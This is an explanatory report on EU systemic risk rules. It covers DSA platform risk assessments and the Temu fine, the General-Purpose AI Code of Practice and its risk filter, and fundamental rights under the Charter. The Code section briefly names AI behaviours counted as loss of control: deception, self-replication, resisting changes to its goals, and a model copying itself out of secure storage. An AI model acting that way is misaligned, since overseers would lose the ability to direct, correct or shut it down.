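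The Board drew on the published versions of those assessments, along with audit reports, advertising archives and data on moderation decisions. It also took evidence from national authorities, researchers and civil society organisations. *Elections, health, scams* (2026) describes the contribution made by EFCSN, a network of fact-checkers. The Board could include a risk that companies had not identified if several independent experts corroborated it. This is a useful check on companies that omit inconvenient risks, and the report applies it to all four categories, from illegal products to mental well-being.

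The Board's report states that it neither gives guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35 nor evaluates whether any company has complied. A platform therefore cannot defend its method by pointing out that the Board described it without criticism. The order of the examples does not imply a ranking.

Watolla's study compared the Board's first report, from November 2025, with the social media platforms' own assessments and concluded that the report mostly summarised them. The report followed the order of Article 34 without identifying which risks were most common or how they varied between member states. It listed mitigation measures without assessing whether they were proportionate or effective, although the DSA calls for best practices. Readers also could not trace most statements to a particular source.

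Watolla's objection that the Board limited itself to harms that had already happened, and so ignored foreseeable ones, seems mistaken. It relies on a sentence stating that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which means nearly the opposite. The second report makes this clearer by distinguishing a risk of harm from harm that actually occurs.

The other criticisms mostly still apply after the second report. The Board now sorts mitigation measures by type of service, so a marketplace can see what other marketplaces do. But it still often attributes observations to unnamed "CSOs" (civil society organisations), and it still declines to call any practice good or best, leaving that to future editions. The Board's caution is understandable because its members may later investigate the same companies. However, the legislators asked for best practices, and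 neither report gives companies a sound way to score a rare, grave harm.

### What the Commission faulted in Temu's assessment

Enforcement has given companies a clearer idea of what counts as a poor risk assessment. On 28 May 2026 Temu became the first company fined for one under the DSA, when the Commission fined it €200 million. This was the second non-compliance decision under the DSA and the largest fine up to then, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. The first decision, a €120 million fine on X, concerned other duties.

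Complaints from consumer groups helped lead to the Commission's case against Temu. *Commission's findings on Temu is a first step*, by the European consumer federation BEUC, says that BEUC complained to the Commission in 2024, while 17 of its members and other groups filed the same complaint with national authorities. The Commission opened proceedings that October and issued preliminary findings in July 2025.

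The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises the final decision, which found three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It had also not properly assessed how its recommender systems, and the influencers who promote its products, could spread illegal products further.

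To test the second point, an independent organisation bought products on Temu as an ordinary customer. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

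The testers selected particular kinds of product, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of Temu's whole catalogue is illegal. The results are still strong evidence against Temu's assessment, because Temu could have bought and tested the same chargers itself. The fault concerning influencers may matter to more companies. Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar at Utrecht University quoted in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), says the Commission had never before acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor for illegal content.

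The three faults the Commission found concern what went into Temu's rating, not how Temu combined likelihood with severity. A company with better evidence could still rank risks by prevalence and put a rare, fatal defect below a common nuisance. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026), an official did tell reporters that Temu's next attempt should be a "state-of-the-art risk assessment", backed by scientific evidence and effective checks on products and sellers.

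Two of Temu's companies have appealed against the fine (Tar and Crofts, 2026, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*). Temu has also submitted the action plan that the decision required, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will carry out a risk analysis specific to its platform, use reliable metrics to measure whether its safeguards work, and examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods. It has four months from the plan's acceptance to deliver an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November.

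On 17 November the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu's risk mitigation is also inadequate. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu had rated toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk categories but did not prioritise them for physical checks.

### Who decides what the interests mean

Before a company can estimate the probability of damage to "civic discourse", it has to decide what healthy public debate looks like. Some legal scholars see this as the main weakness of the DSA's approach. People have political disagreements about what public debate, security or well-being require. Under the DSA, platforms are the first to decide, and their staff can choose a meaning that suits the business. Expressing that choice as a number in a table makes it look like a technical finding.

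These critics add that the language of risk narrows the debate. A company that has mitigated the risks on its list can carry on as before, and nobody has to ask whether a business that earns money by holding people's attention should organise public debate. Regulators can challenge the company's definitions, but they need evidence that will survive a lawsuit from a very rich company. The critics also do not simply want the state to decide instead, since governments can define "public security" in ways that justify repression.

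Some of the companies' own language supports the concern. In its 2024 report, X wrote that many risks on its service "appear as extensions of often already rapidly evolving offline risks" and that bad actors may stay a step ahead. Watolla reads this as shifting responsibility from the platform to its users. Hatred and fraud do exist offline, as X says, but Article 34 requires platforms to assess what the design of their service adds to them, and a definition of risk centred on bad actors makes that assessment easy to neglect.

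Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, proposed an answer before companies had published any reports. Eder agrees that companies should not set the standards alone and finds no legitimate basis for the standards in their terms of service. Eder doesn't want the Commission to define them either, because it is directly bound to respect freedom of expression and the standards would govern lawful speech. Eder's alternative is a "virtuous loop" in which platforms assess their risks, auditors and regulators review the work, civil society organisations contest it, and platforms have to account for those objections in later rounds. The meaning of each interest would become more precise over time without any single institution dictating it. Eder would make consultation mandatory and suggests social media councils to turn competing views into workable proposals.

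The Temu case shows that outsiders can help get a platform's risk assessment corrected. Consumer groups complained, outside testers bought the products, and the company now has to redo its assessment. But much of the pressure on Temu came from the fine, and everyone involved could agree on what an unsafe toy is.

The evidence on civic discourse and elections is less encouraging. Two civil society organisations, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), compared the first two rounds of platform reports on those subjects. They conclude in *From First to Second Iteration* that the second round consolidated existing practice and was not a step in a learning process. Two rounds are too few to refute Eder, especially since critics could read the first reports only after companies had completed the next assessments. The loop also depends on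 outsiders being able to check whether a mitigation measure has worked, so Liberties and EPD want platforms to publish measurable indicators.

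## How the AI Code of Practice turns five interests into four named risks

Platforms have to devise their own lists and scales for rating risks, but providers of general-purpose AI models can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a template. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that providers can use the Code to show they comply with the AI Act.

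Only the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risks. A provider that follows it starts from the same five interests as Article 3(65), but the chapter requires it to assess only four specific risks in every case. The provider itself applies the filter that determines which other risks it must assess.

### From interests to a list of risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* after nine months of drafting. Measure 2.1 of the chapter requires providers to identify systemic risks in two ways.

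The open-ended route begins with Appendix 1.1, which repeats the five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider compiles a list of risks to these interests that could stem from its model and might be systemic. It must draw on a long set of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. It must also consider incidents and near misses with similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its advisory panel of scientists.

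The provider then examines the nature of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, all from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

Six further characteristics only contribute to the case for calling a risk systemic:

- It grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier of what models can do.
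- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is very hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code doesn't specify how many of these six characteristics a risk needs. Presumably it needs none, because a slow and reversible risk can still meet the Act's definition. Having all six also doesn't seem to make up for lacking an essential characteristic, since "essential" would then mean little.

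The provider also looks at where each risk might come from. Appendix 1.3 separates a model's capabilities (what it can do, such as find flaws in software) from its propensities (what it tends to do, such as show discriminatory bias) and from circumstances such as its access to tools or its number of users. After this analysis, the provider must fully assess every risk it judges to be systemic.

Under the other route, every signatory with a model in the stricter tier has to include the four "specified systemic risks" named in Appendix 1.4 on its list, regardless of its own judgement.

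### The four specified risks

The full text of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, defines each of the four.

**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** arise when a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials. A model can do this by making it significantly easier for malicious actors to carry out an attack, for instance by guiding a novice through the design of a weapon, or by significantly increasing the harm an attack could do.

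**Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include behaviour that differs from what people intended, self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems.

**Cyber offence** is the risk that a model could help someone carry out large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition includes both making it easier for attackers to get started and increasing the impact of their attacks, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.

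**Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition singles out long exchanges with a model and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Of the four definitions, only this one mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights.

The four named risks are ways of causing harm rather than interests, and each can damage several interests at once. An epidemic started with a model's help, for example, would damage health, public security and many other interests. Apart from the manipulation that the fourth definition covers, risks to privacy, equal treatment or the environment are included in a provider's assessment only if they pass the filter or follow from one of the four named risks.

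### Scenarios, tiers and the decision to proceed

For each risk on its list, the provider develops scenarios in which the harm might come about. It then gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so providers have nearly as much freedom in estimating risk as platforms do.

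The Code is stricter about the next step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the provider must set its criteria in advance, normally by defining tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The provider must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards.

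Suppose a provider tests for cyber offence with 100 simulated attacks on industrial networks (all figures here are invented). It places models that complete up to 20 attacks in the lowest tier, those that complete 21 to 50 in the middle tier, and the rest in the top tier, which it considers unacceptable without stronger safeguards. Its new model completes 46, which would put it in the middle tier. But skilled users may get more out of the model than the testers did, so the provider has set a margin of ten attacks and treats any score above 40 as top-tier. It therefore can't release the model without stronger safeguards.

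Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act before going any further. The provider might restrict access to vetted customers, train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep it off the market. It must then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, which matters because a company can use a powerful model internally long before customers have access to it.

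Competition gives providers a reason to seek exceptions to this rule. Some frameworks, the documents that set out companies' risk procedures, address what a provider may do if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026 and insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competitors' behaviour, but providers can try to add one through the criteria they write for acceptable risk.

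For risks outside the four, the provider may use "other appropriate" criteria instead of tiers if tiers don't suit the risk. Bias is an obvious candidate, since it is a propensity and the tiers have to refer to capabilities. The provider must still justify its criteria and still can't proceed if the risk is unacceptable. But it doesn't have to set a measurable level that its model has not yet reached. It also doesn't have to forecast when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, because the Code requires such forecasts only for risks with tiers.

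### Taking discrimination through the filter

Suppose 300 software companies build a new frontier model into products that rank job applicants, and the model ranks people with North African names slightly below other equally qualified applicants. Non-discrimination is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the model's provider adds this to its list of candidate risks.

The risk seems to have two of the three essential characteristics. It has a significant impact on the EU market because it affects access to jobs at thousands of employers, and it propagates across the value chain because one flaw in the model reappears in 300 products. It also has several contributing characteristics. It grows with reach, it is hard to reverse because few rejected applicants learn why they were rejected, and one provider's training decisions affect a very large number of people.

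Discrimination may not meet the remaining requirement, that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A much weaker model trained on similar text would probably also rank the same applicants lower, so on a strict reading the provider can leave discrimination out of its assessment, however many applicants it affects.

The Code's structure gives this strict reading some support. The Code lists a risk's growth with model capability among the contributing characteristics, which would be rather redundant if such growth were already enough to make the risk specific to advanced models.

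But the strict reading is hard to reconcile with the four named risks. Weaker models can write phishing emails and persuasive falsehoods, yet the Code treats cyber offence and manipulation as systemic because an advanced model can make them significantly worse. Under the same standard, the question for discrimination would be whether advanced capabilities make biased treatment substantially worse than it was with older models.

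There is some evidence that they can. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, cites research in which larger models could become more prejudiced against African American English even as they got better at understanding it. The research dates from early 2024 and concerns one American dialect, so it shows only that scale can worsen one kind of bias, not that today's best models discriminate more overall.

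A more capable model can also cause more discrimination without being more biased. An employer who would never have let a clumsy older model reject applicants may trust a fluent new one to do it, and the same small bias then affects far more people.

Whether discrimination passes the filter is therefore partly an empirical question. The provider could investigate it cheaply by giving its new model and an older one thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A larger gap between names in the new model would be a good reason to assess discrimination as a systemic risk. An equal gap would be evidence for leaving it out, though not for ignoring how employers use the model. The Code requires the provider to describe its identification process in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, so the Office should at least be able to see if the provider excluded discrimination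 without such evidence.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Discrimination was originally on the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, November 2024) listed six mandatory risks. Four resembled the final ones, although the entry on persuasion and manipulation was wider and mentioned election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The other two were large-scale illegal discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research.

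The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) followed in December and cut the number of risks to five by moving automated AI research into an entry on loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination but excluded intentional misuse. The draft linked manipulation to "high-impact capabilities of models" but attributed discrimination to "model propensities". On a literal reading, the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so discrimination was already the more vulnerable of the two.

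In March 2025 the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) asked providers to select risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), the draft kept only four risks compulsory. It moved discrimination to a second list, alongside privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and democratic processes, and now called that list optional. It also made risk tiers mandatory only for the four compulsory risks.

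| Version | Mandatory risks | Discrimination | Risks to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | Mandatory | Mandatory as part of persuasion and manipulation; providers may consider others |
| December 2024 | 5 | Mandatory, except intentional misuse | Mandatory as part of harmful manipulation; providers must consider others |
| March 2025 | 4 | Optional | Harmful manipulation mandatory; others optional |
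| July 2025 (final) | 4 | Must be considered, then filtered | Harmful manipulation mandatory; others must be considered, then filtered |

### The objections and the drafters' reply

Civil society groups had objected to the list of risks since the first draft. CDT (2024) complained in its submission that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights risks for which there was already evidence. The third draft drew far more opposition. CAIDP, an AI policy group that took part in the drafting, protested that assessing threats to rights was now optional. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, repeated its earlier concerns about the selection of risks in *EU AI Act*. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that independent assessors would examine only the risks the provider itself had identified, so if a provider overlooked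 discrimination, the assessors would not examine it either.

The objection with the most political weight came from people who had negotiated the AI Act. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the Commission's vice-president for technology that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of the agreement. The signatories included the European Parliament's lead negotiators from several parties and the former Spanish minister who had represented the member states. Benifei also told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the change.

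They argue that the drafters confused two legal questions. Capabilities help determine which models belong in the stricter tier, but the provider of a model in that tier has to assess any systemic risk it poses to the five interests. CDT makes nearly the same argument and objects that the draft added a second condition that isn't in the Act.

This argument is weakened by the Act's definition of systemic risk, which also refers to capabilities and covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The letter quotes other parts of that definition but doesn't address these words. Eight negotiators wrote the letter a year after the legislators adopted the Act. Their account of what the negotiators intended is informative, but it can't change the text that courts interpret.

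The letter's argument about reach is more persuasive. The Commission can place a model in the tier partly because many businesses and people use it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that, by the company's account, used too little computing power to meet the automatic threshold. If the Commission designated such a model for its popularity, a filter that admits only capability-driven risks could remove much of the reason for designating it.

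The drafters gave their main reply in the third draft itself. CDT quotes them as explaining that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the GDPR and the DSA. This argument has some merit, because a recruitment company knows which jobs its software is for and can compare outcomes across groups of real applicants, which the model's provider usually can't do.

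CDT answers that these laws leave gaps. The DSA's risk duties reach a model provider only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover every product built on a powerful model, and where they do apply, the product's developer has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce itself. A recruitment company, for example, can't retrain somebody else's model. The drafters' reply has also become weaker since they gave it. Anti-discrimination law and the GDPR still apply, but the 2026 amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

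When the final Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter restated their position in a statement the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the text. They called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the Act's definition. They had written the chapter assuming it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, but worried that hundreds of models would soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. They therefore urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

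The chairs interpret the definition's opening words better than their critics do, but the critics are right about Recital 110, which gives bias and discrimination as an example. The same definition binds companies that never signed the Code, so the AI Office has reason to settle the matter itself. For that reason, it suggested in a note in the second draft that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines.

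### What the final text restored

The final version dropped the label "optional" but did not return discrimination to the mandatory list. Signatories must now draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include discrimination, when they compile candidate risks. They can use looser criteria only where risk tiers are unsuitable, whereas the third draft let them skip tiers for any risk outside the four. The examples also now include public mental health and concentration of power, which are not in the third draft's optional list as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give it.

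CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the Parliament's group on implementing the AI Act, accepted the final code as a balance between the concerns of industry and civil society, reached under considerable lobbying pressure. They called on all providers to sign.

The critics got a better procedure, which requires providers to consider discrimination, but a provider can still exclude it after finding that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still disagree with an exclusion. Since August 2026, it has had the power to act on that disagreement.

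### Which harms providers must report, and how fast

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Under Measure 9.3, the time starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| First report due within | Incident | Interests most directly affected |
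|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Safety, public security |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out of secure storage | Public security |
| 10 days | A person's death | Safety, public health |
| 15 days | Serious harm to a person's physical or mental health | Public health |
| 15 days | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Fundamental rights |
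| 15 days | Serious harm to property or the environment | Society as a whole |

The provider updates its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Although the deadlines for the initial report don't rank the interests by importance, a failing power grid has an earlier deadline than a death, probably because authorities can still limit the damage from a blackout if they hear about it quickly.

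The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for democratic processes, economic security, concentration of power or non-human welfare, which make up much of what it covers under "society as a whole". A deadline applies to public health only through harm to particular people, so a model that slightly worsened the mood of millions might never trigger a report.

The deadlines don't match the list of mandatory risks either. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, but no entry in Measure 9.3 mentions it. Suppose someone uses a model to persuade 100,000 voters with invented stories about a candidate. If the campaign unlawfully exploits their personal data, the provider has 15 days to report a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights. If the campaign uses no personal data and breaks no other such obligation, the provider may have nothing to report, even if the stories changed the election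 result.

By contrast, a provider may have left discrimination out of its risk assessment, but if its model leads employers to breach EU equality law, it must still report the breach within 15 days. The report could then affect later assessments, because Measure 2.1 requires providers to consider serious incidents when they compile candidate risks. Discrimination would still have to pass the same filter, and the report would provide better evidence of the harm but not necessarily of its link to advanced capabilities.

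### Who has signed, and what they assess

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Kroet (2025) put the number at about 26 when the Commission first announced the signatories in August 2025.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the Code to prove compliance on the subjects it covers, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign at all. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. The AI Act still binds these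 three companies if they place such models on the EU market, but none of them has promised to assess the four named risks in the way the Code prescribes.

The list of signatories also overstates how many companies carry out these assessments, because the safety chapter is relevant only to providers with a model in the stricter tier. The chairs expected at most 15 such providers.

A company framework from November 2025, posted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows the Code's structure in practice. It defines systemic risks by reference to all five interests. It then names cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as its four primary categories, and allows for "any additional systemic risks specific to the model's capabilities". That last phrase repeats the Code's filter, so discrimination would face the same obstacle as in the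 Code. The company has not committed in advance to a fifth risk.

Such a framework allows a company to consider other interests but doesn't show whether it ever does. Model Reports would be better evidence, because in them providers describe how they identified a particular model's risks. Signatories must give these reports to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market, and update them at least every six months for their most capable models unless little has changed. But Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A provider that has concluded that discrimination is not a systemic risk can therefore argue that it need not publish its reasons.

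## Fundamental rights

A very large platform must assess discrimination because Article 34(1)(b) of the DSA names non-discrimination among seven fundamental rights, whereas a provider following the Code can exclude discrimination from its assessment. In EU law, a fundamental right is a basic entitlement that public authorities must respect and that courts can enforce against them. The Charter, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009, sets out such rights in fifty articles, ranging from the ban on torture to access to a free job-placement service.

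The second report of the European Board for Digital Services quotes the DSA's list of fundamental rights, including the Charter articles. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Charter article | Right named in the DSA | Example of a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human dignity | A video site promotes footage of a dying accident victim |
| 7 | Private and family life | A stalker finds someone's home through a location tag |
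| 8 | Protection of personal data | Hackers publish users' viewing histories |
| 11 | Expression and information, including media freedom and pluralism | A filter deletes lawful news reports |
| 21 | Non-discrimination | A feed shows engineering jobs mainly to men |
| 24 | Rights of the child | Strangers can see a child's profile by default |
| 38 | A high level of consumer protection | Fake reviews sell a useless product |

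Consumer protection differs from the other six rights the DSA lists because lawyers class it as a principle, which an individual usually can't enforce in court without more specific legislation. Article 38 of the Charter sets it as a goal that EU policies must achieve. The DSA still calls it a fundamental right, so a platform has to assess risks to it as well.

The words "in particular" before the list mean that other Charter rights also count if the service affects them. A social network that deletes a page announcing a demonstration affects freedom of assembly (Article 12), and a marketplace that suspends a trader affects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16). A platform that leaves a listed right, such as non-discrimination, out of its report has ignored the text of the law. But a regulator who objects to the omission of an unlisted right, such as freedom of assembly, must first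 show that the service foreseeably affects it.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), refers to "fundamental rights" without naming any. Article 1 ties the phrase to the Charter, so any of the Charter's fifty articles on rights could be relevant, but an assessment will not necessarily cover any particular one. The CMPF notes that the DSA treats media pluralism as a primary concern, while the AI Act does not expressly regulate it. A model provider could therefore leave media pluralism out of its assessment without contradicting the definition's wording.

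### Harming a right without violating it

The Charter doesn't normally bind companies. Its Article 51 addresses EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. If a social network deletes a citizen's post under its own rules, she usually can't invoke the Charter's right to freedom of expression against the network, although she could invoke it against a ministry that ordered the deletion.

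Some Charter rights can be enforced against private parties. In *Egenberger* (2018), the Court of Justice let a job applicant rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a private employer, a Protestant organisation in Germany. The Court has not extended this to every Charter right, but the DSA's duties don't depend on whether a right binds platforms directly, because Article 34 refers to "negative effects for the exercise" of rights, not to violations.

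An effect on a right means that people can in fact do less of what the right protects than they otherwise could. An interference is an effect for which somebody bound by the right, normally a public authority, is responsible. A violation is an interference that the authority can't justify.

If a social network's filter against terrorist propaganda also deletes a tenth of the clips that journalists post from a war, it affects freedom of expression and information. The state has interfered with that right if a statute requires the filter, but not if the company chose it independently. Whether the state's interference violates the right depends on the state's reasons. The public loses the same clips either way, and Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the company to assess that loss in both cases.

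Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can arise from negative effects on fundamental rights, but the duty to report serious incidents covers only breaches of EU-law obligations that protect those rights. A provider may therefore have to assess a lawful loss of privacy without having to report it.

Private choice becomes hard to distinguish from public interference when a platform reduces a risk because Article 35 requires it to. Del Campo and colleagues argue that moderating lawful posts under a legal mandate is a public interference, even though a company's staff make each decision. Platforms already demoted or removed lawful material voluntarily before the DSA, but once the law requires them to reduce the harm such material causes, the state has to justify the result. Del Campo and colleagues also argue that the fear of fines worsens the problem by giving companies more reason to remove too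 much than to look for the right balance.

This is convincing where the company would not have acted without the DSA. It is harder to apply to a rule the company already had for commercial reasons, such as a ban on gore, which advertisers dislike. The rule's wording may not change after the DSA takes effect, and an outsider can't tell how much of its enforcement is due to the law.

Del Campo and colleagues also discuss the legal scholar Martin Husovec's proposal to allow platforms to use only content-neutral measures against lawful but risky posts. Platforms could, for instance, slow down the forwarding of all messages, but not demote one opinion. Del Campo's group agrees that the Commission can't demand content-based measures against lawful speech, but doesn't think neutrality is always enough. A city can replace car lanes with cycle lanes fairly freely because nobody has a fundamental right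 to drive to work quickly, but a state needs much better reasons to make a company design its product to discourage people from speaking.

### Applying the proportionality test

Those reasons have to satisfy Article 52(1) of the Charter. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect other people's rights. It must also be necessary and proportionate.

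Suppose users of a network post 2,000 illegal threats a day against women in politics (all figures here are invented). A strict filter would automatically delete 1,900 of them, along with 9,500 lawful posts, many by women quoting threats they have received. A milder filter that sends doubtful posts to human moderators would delete 1,700 threats and 300 lawful posts. Suppose also that parliament passes a law requiring the strict filter.

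The law provides a legal basis if it describes clearly enough what platforms must delete. A bare duty to reduce "systemic risk" would be a more doubtful basis because, as Del Campo and colleagues object, the term is vague. Unlike a ban on all posts about politicians, the filter leaves the essence of free expression intact, because people can still criticise them. The filter also has a legitimate aim and clearly helps to achieve it.

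A measure is necessary only if no less restrictive one would work equally well. The milder filter restricts far less speech but misses 200 more threats, so the strict filter arguably passes this test. The strict filter probably fails the last test, which weighs benefit against harm. Catching those 200 threats means deleting 9,200 more lawful posts, or 46 for each threat, and some of the people silenced are the ones the law is supposed to protect. The answer could change if most of the credible death threats were among the 200.

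A company choosing between the two filters on its own initiative isn't directly bound by Article 52(1) of the Charter, but the DSA requires much of the same reasoning. Article 35 requires mitigation to be proportionate and to take particular account of fundamental rights. Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their terms and conditions proportionately, with due regard to users' Charter rights. Requiring human moderators would add to the company's costs, so a regulator that did so would also have to take into account the company's freedom to conduct a business.

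### How both deletion and neglect can silence people

In that example, both the threats and the filter can limit freedom of expression. The threats may drive women out of public debate, and the filter deletes what some of them write about the threats. An assessor who considers only how moderation restricts expression would miss the effect of the threats.

The Board's second report recognises that unjustified restrictions on what people can post and unsafe environments that discourage them from posting at all are both risks to expression. Companies and civil society organisations told the Board about both. Facebook's 2025 assessment lists both "over-enforcement" and the failure to take down content that breaks its rules as risks to expression. The Board adds that these risks concern the systems that spread or moderate content, not individual posts.

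The report identifies several causes of excessive removal. Automated systems misread context and cultural references, and human moderators bring their own biases or lack time. Users can also abuse the rules by organising mass reporting campaigns to get someone's account restricted, or by sending false copyright notices to suppress a competitor. Some organisations also said that creators who live on advertising revenue may avoid a subject if they think the platform will stop paying them for covering it.

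The Board also describes public figures, especially women, who face harassment and deepfakes. The fact-checkers' network EFCSN told it that large numbers of posts from fake accounts can drown out what real people say.

That last argument holds for fake accounts that bury a local campaigner's posts, because they reduce her ability to reach people. But almost any unpleasant post makes somebody less willing to speak, so a platform could use the same reasoning to justify deleting ordinary political abuse in the name of free speech. The Board guards against this in its discussion of civic discourse by insisting that people have to tolerate lawful views that some consider controversial. A company that claims posts are silencing people should therefore be able to show who has stopped posting and why. A drop in posts by female candidates after a wave of threats would be reasonable evidence.

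Article 8 of the DSA also forbids authorities to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor everything their users store or transmit, although such monitoring would be a very thorough way to find illegal posts. The Board regards this ban as a safeguard for privacy and personal data as well as expression.

### Equality, privacy and consumers in the Board's report

The Board covers only some of the seven rights in detail. For children's rights, it refers readers to its chapter on minors, and it does not give dignity a separate section. Harms to dignity tend to be classed under related interests. For example, when the European Commission opened its case about sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, it listed the risks as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being.

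The Board reports two problems related to non-discrimination. The first is content that promotes hostility towards people because of their religion, ethnic origin, disability or another characteristic. Some of it is coded, using apparently harmless images that have acquired a violent meaning, and automated moderation often misses it, particularly in the languages of smaller communities. The second is exclusion by the service itself. Booking.com notes in its assessment that users with disabilities or limited digital skills may be unable to use its features and so have fewer choices of where to travel.

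Some civil society organisations also observed that recommender systems can disadvantage groups by showing them different content. This problem deserves more attention because it can occur even when no user posts anything hateful. For example, a platform that removes every racist comment could still show well-paid jobs mainly to one ethnic group.

The section on privacy has a similar bias towards misconduct by users. It covers stalking, the publication of private addresses, and surveillance apps installed by abusive partners. It also mentions parents who earn money from videos of their children, and accidental disclosure of users' locations. XVideos, a pornography site, acknowledged that leaked viewing histories could expose people to blackmail. But the section doesn't discuss the profiles that platforms themselves build for advertising. The GDPR already regulates those profiles, which may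 explain the omission, but Article 34 still requires companies to consider how their own data practices influence each risk.

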